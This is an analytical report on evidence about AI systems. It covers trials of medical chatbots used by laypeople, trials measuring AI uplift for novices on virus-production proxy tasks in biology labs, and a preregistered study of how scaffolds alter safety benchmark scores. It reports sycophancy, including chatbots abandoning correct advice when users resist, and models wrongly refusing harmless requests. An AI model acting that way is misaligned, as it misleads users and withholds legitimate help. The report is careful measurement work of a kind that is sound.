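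Each participant worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one listed condition. The researchers collected 600 responses per group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

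| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

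The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition. Its odds were 1.76 times as high (interval 1.45 to 2.13), which puts its rate at about 48% at most. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right level of care. Across all four groups, 43.0% of these choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

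With 600 responses per group, the test results for choice of care rule out a gain of more than about 8 percentage points for any of the three models, but not a gain of 4 or 5 points. This estimate is slightly too precise because the calculation treats all responses as independent, although most participants gave two.

Bean, Payne and colleagues preregistered the comparison between the four groups. They added the tests of the models alone afterwards to help explain the results, so the contrast between the models' results alone and the users' results was not part of the original plan. They also changed their rule for ending data collection after a technical fault forced them to replace 98 participants. They had planned for exactly 300 people per group with two responses each, but instead collected 600 responses per group from a varying number of people. They reported the change and it had a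 plausible cause, so it gives little reason to doubt the main result.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

The meta-analysis by Takita and colleagues estimates how often a model gives the right diagnosis when it receives a complete case description, whereas the trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues estimates what a person without medical training concludes after a conversation with a model. A model can do very well on the first measure while its users do badly on the second, as happened in the trial.

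The comparison groups differ too. The accuracy studies compare models with physicians, which is useful to someone thinking of replacing a physician's judgement. A person at home with a headache is more likely to choose between a chatbot and a web search. Testing whether the chatbot makes that person safer requires a group that uses web search, and Takita and colleagues did not design their pool to include one.

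### Where the information was lost

In the trial, the models named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario, but mentioned one in only 68.6% of conversations with participants. Participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, so even when a relevant condition had come up in the conversation, they included it at most about half the time.

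The models' performance dropped partly because people left out information. Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the person mentioned further symptoms later. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Zada and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT incomplete questions like those a worried patient might type. The review reports that expert and non-expert raters both judged 31% of the 94 answers correct.

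The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the person gave more detail. In another, the chatbot gave a participant in Britain an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" was correctly told to go to hospital, while the one with a "terrible" headache was advised to lie down in a dark room.

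People also struggled to pick out the relevant suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random. Some relied on poor cues, including one who thought the AI "seemed pretty confident".

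The scoring may exaggerate the total loss. One match was enough and wrong guesses weren't penalized, so a long list of conditions was more likely to be marked correct than a short one. If the models alone gave longer lists than the participants did, that would explain part of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5%. The choice of care doesn't have this problem, since everyone picked a single option. The gap was much smaller there, with 56.3% for the models alone and under 44.2% for their users, and for Llama 3 this smaller gap was not statistically significant.

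### Why more accuracy studies would not have closed the gap

Adding 249 similar studies to the 83 in the pool would halve the standard error of the average accuracy, from about 2.6 to 1.3 percentage points. These studies would not measure what people tell a chatbot or what they take from its reply, because they involve no users. They could have added little about Llama 3, which named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases on its own, but whose users still did worse than people without a chatbot.

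Even studies of the right task could have led an analyst to the wrong conclusion. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Language models were right in 57.8 to 76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3 to 62.4%. These ranges suggest that access to a model should help the average person, but it made no detectable difference in the trial. Neither range measures how accurately people decide with a model's help.

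Bean, Payne and colleagues also checked two common substitutes for testing with people. For the first, they scored the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, drawn from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

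The second substitute was a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o in 300 conversations with the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants. Their choices of care also varied much too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. If the simulation had predicted which scenarios people find hard, a regression of the human scores on the simulated ones would have had a slope near 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of care, and zero or slightly negative for relevant conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, the slopes are imprecise, but none of their intervals extends much above 0.6.

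Few studies observe what users do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that evidence on symptom assessment came mostly from people's reports of their own use and from checks of chatbot answers. Biology has a similar gap between benchmark scores and what people achieve in a laboratory.

### Limits of the trial

The participants were not ill and had no reason to be afraid. They read about symptoms in a prepared text that also contained irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times article, Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford University network that evaluates medical AI, cautions that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. The direction of the error is unclear, because a real patient knows the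 symptoms better than someone reading about them but may also panic or play them down.

Ten scenarios are also a small sample of the reasons people seek medical advice, and having more participants doesn't make up for this. Most of the scenarios involved common conditions, and a chatbot might help more with rare ones that a person would not think to search for. All the participants lived in one country with a well-known public health website, so the control group may have had unusually good help. The researchers plan similar studies in other countries and languages, according to Newsmax.

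The trial tested models that are now old. According to the article reprinted by CNA, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT's current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial, which the company has retired, and cited internal data. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's authors, a general practitioner, answered this kind of objection by saying that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. OpenAI may well be right that the models' answers have improved, but that alone doesn't show that users make better decisions, and the trial can't settle whether they now do.

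### Later studies with newer systems, trained users and patients

Newer systems still make serious errors when tested alone. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026. According to an abstract reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. It understated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, although it recognised classic ones such as stroke.

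A user's resistance can also change a chatbot's advice. British researchers ran 700 simulated conversations about sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, with five free chatbots. According to Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului*, the chatbots kept correctly recommending a medical assessment in all 350 conversations in which the patient agreed, but in only 225 of the 350 (64%) in which the patient resisted. An accuracy test that scores only the first answer would miss this failure. However, the patients were fictional, and Bean, Payne and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that simulations predict how often it happens with real people.

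Users with medical training seem to gain more, at least in some settings. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% without one. This fits the idea that untrained people have trouble supplying the right details and recognising the right answer. Trials with physicians are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three such trials. Access to AI improved performance in two of them, but physicians with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

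A trial in China contrasts most clearly with the British result. Researchers randomly assigned 2,400 adults without medical training to use either web search or LungDiag, a chatbot that combines GPT-4o with specialist knowledge of lung disease. The trial ran from April to June 2025 and also used hypothetical cases. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports in *الـ AI يتفوق على محركات البحث في تشخيص أمراض الجهاز التنفسي* that LungDiag users answered 81.2% of diagnosis questions correctly, compared with 54.5% for web search users. On questions about the level of care, the figures were 53.4% and 47.1%.

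One of the British groups also used GPT-4o, so the model alone can't explain why one trial found a large benefit for diagnosis and the other found none. The specialist knowledge, the narrower range of diseases or the form of the questions could each explain the difference. The trials' results for the level of care are closer than they look, because the Chinese gain of 6.3 pp is near the upper end of the range of effects consistent with the British results.

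Evidence from real patients is more limited. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients about their symptoms before a clinic visit. Because AMIE asks the questions, less information could be lost at the start of a conversation. The study took place in a primary care clinic, where clinicians watched every conversation live and were ready to step in. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that none of the 98 conversations analysed needed a safety stop, though the reviewers flagged one invented statement and clarified medical points in five cases. In more than half of cases, AMIE's suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

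Zero safety stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be high for a service with millions of users. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients who talk to AMIE make safer decisions than those who don't.

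## A preregistered trial of AI help in laboratory biology

Most evaluations of AI and biological weapons, like those of medical advice, score a model's answers to written questions. The danger depends more on uplift, or how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. One large preregistered trial has measured uplift in a working laboratory. Its researchers took unusual care, but so few participants succeeded in either group that it is still unclear how much the AI helped.

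### How the trial worked

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model virus production, using substitutes chosen for safety. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Before starting, everyone had four hours of training in using language models.

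Participants knew which group they were in, but two coordinators collected their samples under coded names and mixed the groups together so that the staff scoring them would not know. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before the participants began. They registered a detailed statistical plan while the trial was running, before the analysts learned who had used AI.

The primary outcome was success on all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI achieved this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher.

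### How low success rates cost the trial its power

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial from pilot simulations. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect that difference. (Some of the observed rates below are this reference's own arithmetic from the published ratios and differences.)

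| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with AI | Observed, internet only | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The plan's assumptions were about right for cell culture in the internet group but far too optimistic for the other two tasks. Because the primary outcome required success on all three tasks, its success rate could not exceed that of the hardest task. Subject experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey were also too optimistic, predicting success rates of 12% in the internet group and 27% in the AI group. At those rates, the planned test would still have had about 76% power.

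The precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on how many people succeed, not on how many take part. If a of n₁ people succeed in one group and b of n₂ in the other, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂).

With the 31 and 14 successes that the plan implied, this is 0.28, and the 95% interval extends from the estimate divided by 1.7 to the estimate multiplied by 1.7. With 4 and 5 successes it is 0.65, and the factor grows to 3.6. (Hong and colleagues used a slightly different method, which gives a slightly narrower interval.)

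Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the internet group's observed success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%) and about 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The 36% figure may be too high, because the analysts used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the originally planned test when successes are few. By this reference's calculation, the power of Fisher's test for the same effect is about 23%. With five successes in the internet group, 13 people in the AI group would have had to succeed for the result to be significant. A trial with 90% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 would need roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times the actual group size.

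These power figures are uncertain because they depend on the true success rate being five in 76. The data are compatible with true rates from about 3% to 14%.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

AI access in mid-2025 very probably did not help novices as much as the researchers expected when they designed the trial. They assumed it would add 21.6 percentage points, but the upper end of the interval is 6.9.

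However, a gain of 6.9 points would more than double the internet group's success rate. Whether that counts as small depends on the concern. It would matter little to a teacher who wants most of a class to finish an exercise, but it could matter a great deal if the concern is how many people in a large population could produce a dangerous virus.

For the same reason, the result of an equivalence test depends on whether the margin is set for the difference or the ratio. By the approximate formulas, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 7.7 points worse to 4.9 points better, so the trial would pass with a margin of 10 points. The 90% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.27 to 2.3, so the trial would fail if the margin were a doubling. An analyst who picked the margin after seeing these figures could defend either conclusion. The registered analysis tested only whether AI users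 succeeded more often, so readers had no agreed standard for calling the effect negligible.

### Hints of a benefit in the other outcomes

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. If AI made no difference and the tasks were independent, the AI group would lead on at least four of the five about 19% of the time.

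Cell culture came closest to a significant result, with a risk ratio of 1.25 (interval 0.97 to 1.62, one-sided p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). AI users also completed this task about six days sooner on average over the study period. Hong and colleagues state in their discussion that AI access improved cell culture performance, which is plausible but a stronger claim than the registered comparison of all participants supports. They did not correct for testing several outcomes, and because attendance comes after random assignment, restricting the analysis to regular attenders can unbalance the groups.

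They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more AI users than internet users completed the step. These results are not independent, because someone who completes the fourth step of a task has usually completed the first three. An early lead therefore carries through to later steps, much as shared test items make separate benchmark studies agree. A statistical model that treats each task as a sequence of steps put the probability that AI users tended to get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is suggestive evidence that AI helped people start and make progress, though it did not clearly help them finish.

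### Pooling the tasks after the primary result

Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a hierarchical model. In outline, for participant i and task j, it is

log-odds of success = α_j + β_j × AI_i + u_i

where α_j reflects how easy the task is, β_j is the effect of AI on that task, AI_i is 1 for people with AI access and 0 for the rest, and u_i is the participant's general skill. The model assumes that the five effects β_j come from one distribution, and it estimates the average and spread of that distribution. It therefore resembles a random-effects meta-analysis within a single trial, with tasks in place of studies. A task with few successes has an imprecise effect of its own, so the model pulls its estimate towards the average of the others.

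For the three core tasks together, the model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. For a new task of a similar kind, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps. (The upper limit matches that of the registered result only by coincidence.)

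Pooling made the estimate much more precise. The registered analysis relied on 9 successes, whereas the five tasks together had about 279. The upper end of the interval for the core tasks was 11 times the lower end before pooling and 3.4 times after. The model also accounted for the same people attempting several tasks, which a simple average of the five results would not have done.

But the extra successes come mostly from the easier tasks. By this reference's count, 217 of the 279 were in cell culture or the introductory pipetting task, and pipetting was not part of the primary outcome. The model's estimate for the hard tasks therefore depends partly on the assumption that AI helps with hard tasks about as much as with easy ones. Five tasks are too few to test this assumption well or to show much about how the effect varies across tasks, so the estimate for a new task depends noticeably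 on the starting assumptions. The tasks were also linked, since participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

The analysis is also weaker evidence because Hong and colleagues chose it after they knew that the primary analysis had too few successes. If AI users had done much better on the primary outcome, there would have been less reason to pool. They fitted four models and selected one by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting, which is a fairer criterion than the size of the effect. All four gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The selected model scored −309.0 and the version without pooling across tasks scored −310.8, so there was almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

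The result is best read as a reasonable estimate of what the whole trial suggests, not as a confirmed benefit. It would have carried more weight if Hong and colleagues had registered the same statistical model as their primary analysis, but its interval would still have included the possibility of no effect.

### What changed during the trial

Hong and colleagues disclose several departures from the original plan:

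- On the second day, they added an easier standard for the introductory task so that more people could move on to the others. Anyone who still hadn't met it by day 10 could also move on.
- Before anyone submitted a sample for molecular cloning, they lowered the amount of material required to a fifth of the original figure.
- After the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI, they lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original. They explain that the supplies they had provided limited what participants could produce.
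- In the later statistical plan, they replaced the registered test with Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small numbers.
- The AI group gained access to GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last 5.

The change to the threshold for virus production is the most serious, because it affected the primary outcome and came after data collection. Blinding makes it acceptable, because the researchers could not have chosen a threshold to favour one group without knowing which samples belonged to it. A lower threshold can also only add successes. The change of statistical test did not affect the conclusion, because the AI group did slightly worse and no test for an AI advantage would have been significant.

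Because new models came out during the trial, it estimated the effect of access to whichever leading models were available that summer, not the effect of any one model. GPT-5 arrived with less than a third of the sessions left, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-5's own effect.

### A computer-based study with a large effect

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit for novices who worked only at a computer. (This is a different team from Zhang, Xu and Ni, who compared intensive-care trials.) The study covered eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. According to the abstract, people with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

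That figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so it was closer to 3.5 times as high. The two measures are similar when success is rare but differ more as it becomes common. If half of the internet group had been right, the same odds ratio would have meant 81% accuracy with AI, only 1.6 times as high.

The benefit appeared in seven of the eight sets. On a virology troubleshooting test, the average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without. The exception was a long virology problem on which people scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without, a difference that was not significant. The instructions for that problem accidentally omitted a required section. Both groups had also received the key scientific paper, which Zhang and colleagues suggest left AI with less to contribute. If so, part of the advantage elsewhere came from finding information, which is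 only one of the difficulties in a laboratory.

The design was less rigorous than that of the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science or engineering background worked on six of the sets, switching between AI and internet-only access from one task to the next in a fixed order. This controls for differences in ability, because each person is compared with themselves. But ten people are a small sample of how novices use AI, however many questions they answer. A separate group of 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on the two coding sets with either AI or internet-only access, and most did one task each. The methods section doesn't mention preregistration.

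Some participants also had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than the Boston students did. Even so, they often scored below the models working alone. A few found some of the public test questions online and were asked not to look at the answers. An effect as large as the one reported is still unlikely to be pure error, but these problems make its exact size less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

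### A laboratory pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees without laboratory experience were given a three-day task. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an earlier reasoning model. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to reduce any difference between the groups.

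| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The risk ratio is 3 by the first measure, 1.3 by the second and 1.5 by the third. Romero-Severson and colleagues deserve credit for reporting all three, because they could have reported only the first attempt and claimed that AI tripled success. With five people per group, a one-sided exact test can reach significance only if the number of successes differs by at least four between the groups. If journals published such pilots only when they were significant, every published one would show uplift of at least 80 percentage points.

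Romero-Severson and colleagues state that their study had too little power for significance testing. They argue that such studies should mainly describe how people use AI and where they go wrong. They also advise choosing tasks that few or no people can complete without AI, because their own task was too easy to reveal a difference. The later trial shows the risk in that advice, since a comparison also reveals little when the task is so hard that most people fail even with AI. Both teams recommend measuring partial progress, which can avoid this problem.

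### What a pool of all three studies would estimate

An analyst could convert the three results to odds ratios and combine them. The calculation below is original to this report and uses the confirmed product as the pilot's outcome.

| Study | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, core tasks | 0.78 (0.20 to 3.0) | 11% | 33% |
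| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 86% | 51% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, confirmed product | 2.25 (0.18 to 28) | 3% | 16% |

A fixed-effect analysis gives a pooled odds ratio of 3.4, with an interval from 2.2 to 5.3. This is not strong evidence that AI helps novices with laboratory work, because 86% of the weight belongs to a study in which nobody entered a laboratory. That study has so much weight because its participants completed many more tasks, which made its result more precise.

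A random-effects analysis gives 2.2, with an interval from 0.6 to 7.3. This is more cautious, but the average still has no clear meaning because it mixes results on answering questions with results on laboratory work, in proportions that depend on which studies exist. As with the medical accuracy studies, adding more computer-based studies would narrow the interval without showing what novices can do in a laboratory.

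Comparing the studies is more useful than averaging them. The odds ratio in the computer-based study was 5.3 times that in the laboratory trial, with an interval from about 1.3 to 22. The gap is probably not due to chance alone, although its size is very uncertain. The studies also differed in their participants, tasks and scoring, so the gap may not come from the difference between knowing a procedure and being able to carry it out. To isolate the effect of that difference, researchers would need to randomly assign similar novices to AI or internet access and test them on both written and practical versions of the same tasks.

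For decisions about laboratory work, the 153-person trial deserves the most weight despite its low power, because it measured the relevant outcome. Its wide interval accurately reflects how uncertain that outcome remains. The computer-based study produced a narrow interval, but for a different outcome. The pilot adds almost nothing to the estimate, though it showed that such a trial was feasible.

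### Whether newer models would help more

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using models released this year, although a recent or obscure one may exist. How much newer models would help depends partly on why the earlier ones helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill that text can't easily convey. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation.

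Bad advice is the other main explanation. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers in the cloning task. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but both groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, describes answers that "looked plausible but were wrong" in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. According to a summary by Homeland Security Newswire, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice. More accurate models could remove this obstacle, but they would help less with a lack of manual skill.

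The trial can't show how much each obstacle mattered, because it randomised access to AI, not the quality of the advice. Within the AI group, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). This result is also consistent with either no benefit or a large one. People who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

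## One preregistered evaluation of six models under four deployment setups

The laboratory trial was imprecise because few participants succeeded. An automated evaluation can avoid this problem because a model can answer thousands of questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change the safety scores of six language models, and preregistered the hypotheses, the main analysis and the equivalence margin. Its 60,112 scored answers give narrow confidence intervals for the average effects, but the averages hide large effects in opposite directions. A revision in October 2026 changed several findings. The figures below come from that revision unless they describe the earlier version.

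### The models, scaffolds and benchmarks

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each received the same 2,617 benchmark items in four configurations:

- Direct use: the model receives the item and answers it in a single call.
- ReAct: the model writes out its reasoning, may call a tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds. Its tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
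- Multi-agent critic: the model drafts an answer, a second copy with different instructions checks it for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the item into sub-questions, answers each one separately, and combines the partial answers into a final one.

| Benchmark | Items | What counts as a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | The correct option, which is "unknown" if the passage doesn't settle the question |
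| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true option, not a common misconception |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | A helpful reply to 375 harmless requests and a refusal of 125 harmful ones |
| Sycophancy | 500 | The option that doesn't simply agree with the user's stated views |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers, which made up 80.7% of the data, by reading the chosen letter. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers to XSTest and OR-Bench after software had removed signs of which model and scaffold produced them. Claude Opus 4.6 then rechecked a sample and gave the same verdict in 94.7% of 3,451 records. This suggests consistent scoring, but two language models can share a bias, so a check by people would be stronger.

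### Small effects that are both significant and equivalent

| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 pp | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent critic | 75.0% | −0.8 pp | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 pp | −8.1 to −6.4 |

The two small effects are statistically significant, since their 95% intervals exclude zero. They also pass the equivalence test, because their 90% intervals (−1.19 to −0.30 pp for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 pp for the critic) lie within the ±2 pp margin. These scaffolds probably lower the average score slightly, but by less than the smallest difference that Gringras thought could affect a deployment decision. Both would have failed the test with a ±1 pp margin, so it matters that the margin was fixed in advance.

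Asking the same items in every configuration also made the study more precise. If an analyst treated the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for ReAct would be −1.7 to 0.2 pp, which includes zero.

In the ReAct setup, the model made a further call only if it used a tool, which it did in 24% of the records that include this information. In the rest, ReAct was a single call with a longer prompt. A small effect here is therefore weak evidence about agents that search the web, remember past work or take actions.

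Map-reduce had a much larger effect. A drop of 7.3 pp means about one additional failure for every 14 items (1 / 0.073). Medical researchers call this figure the number needed to harm.

### Opposite effects behind the averages

The pooled score combines four different ideas of safety, weighted mainly by the number of items in each benchmark. The table shows the percentage-point change from direct use, calculated from items that a model answered in both configurations.

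| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

The critic's average effect is close to zero because a loss on BBQ and a gain on TruthfulQA largely cancel. Without TruthfulQA, the average would be about −3 pp (this reference's calculation), which is outside the margin. Only 4 of the 12 results in the table pass the equivalence test on their own. The pooled result is correct for this mix of items, but another evaluator could reasonably choose a different mix and reach the opposite conclusion.

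With the critic, accuracy on BBQ fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't. This is probably because a model told to look for bias tends to answer "unknown" even when the passage settles the question. That makes the model less useful but not more prejudiced, so the loss on BBQ is also not what most readers would take "less safe" to mean.

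A second experiment supports this explanation. It compared chains with the same number of calls but different instructions. The strongest instruction to review for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 pp (Opus) to 22.0 pp (Mistral). A similar instruction to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 0.4 to 18.7 pp. The effect of a critic therefore depends heavily on its prompt, and the pooled −0.8 pp applies to one particular critic.

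The gain on XSTest and OR-Bench under map-reduce also needs careful interpretation, because a model can score higher simply by refusing less. GPT-5.2 improved, wrongly refusing 37.1% of harmless requests with map-reduce, compared with 57.1% in direct use. But Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Three-quarters of the items are harmless, so lowering both refusal rates by 10 pp would raise a model's score by 5 pp.

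The models differed most on sycophancy. Map-reduce barely changed the average, but two models moved far in opposite directions on the same items.

| Model | Safe answers, direct use | Safe answers, map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 pp |
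| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 pp |

With about 500 items per cell, the margin of error for each change is roughly 5 to 6 percentage points. The three smaller changes may be due to chance, but the changes for Opus and Llama are far too large to be. A developer who read only the average would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy, which is badly wrong for both Opus and Llama.

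Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. The sycophancy items include details about a user, such as political views, and some sub-questions repeated those details. Opus repeated them on 50.4% of items and Llama on 25.8%. Opus resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time when it repeated the details and 46.0% when it did not. For Llama, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Map-reduce may therefore help when it separates the question from the user's opinions and harm when it repeats them. However, Gringras did this analysis after the results were in, and a model may repeat the user's views mainly on items where they are hardest to ignore.

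Across all the benchmarks, the change under map-reduce ranged from −15.5 pp for Opus to +0.9 pp for Llama. The narrow interval around −7.3 pp doesn't reflect this range because it comes from resampling the test items while keeping the same six models. Treating the six models as a random sample of models and weighting them equally gives an average of −7.0 pp, with a 95% interval from about −14.6 to 0.6 pp (this reference's own calculation). The evaluation therefore estimates the average for these six models much more precisely than the average for models in general.

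### How map-reduce lost the answer options

In the map-reduce scaffold, each worker (a call that answers one sub-question) sees only its sub-question, so the workers don't see a multiple-choice item's answer options. The final call sees the whole item again. To confirm that the workers' prompts lacked the options, Gringras recorded the prompts in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original items contained markers for answer options, but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts did.

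A follow-up test added the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ items and 100 TruthfulQA items.

| Model | Direct use | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 of 200 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
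| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models combined, restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss. The shares for individual models are much less certain. The interval for GPT-5.2, for example, runs from 4% to 67%. The workers received a new instruction along with the options, so the test can't show exactly how much of the loss came from the missing options. The test also left out two of the four benchmarks, so it can't be used to break down the pooled drop of 7.3 percentage points.

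Other comparisons support this conclusion. On a set of 200 items, asking models to reason at length in a single call, with the options still in view, changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.5 pp, while map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30.0 pp. Longer reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain the loss. In a test of DeepSeek on 50 BBQ items, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lost 28 pp, whereas a version built with the agent framework LangChain, whose workers also saw the original question, lost only 4 pp.

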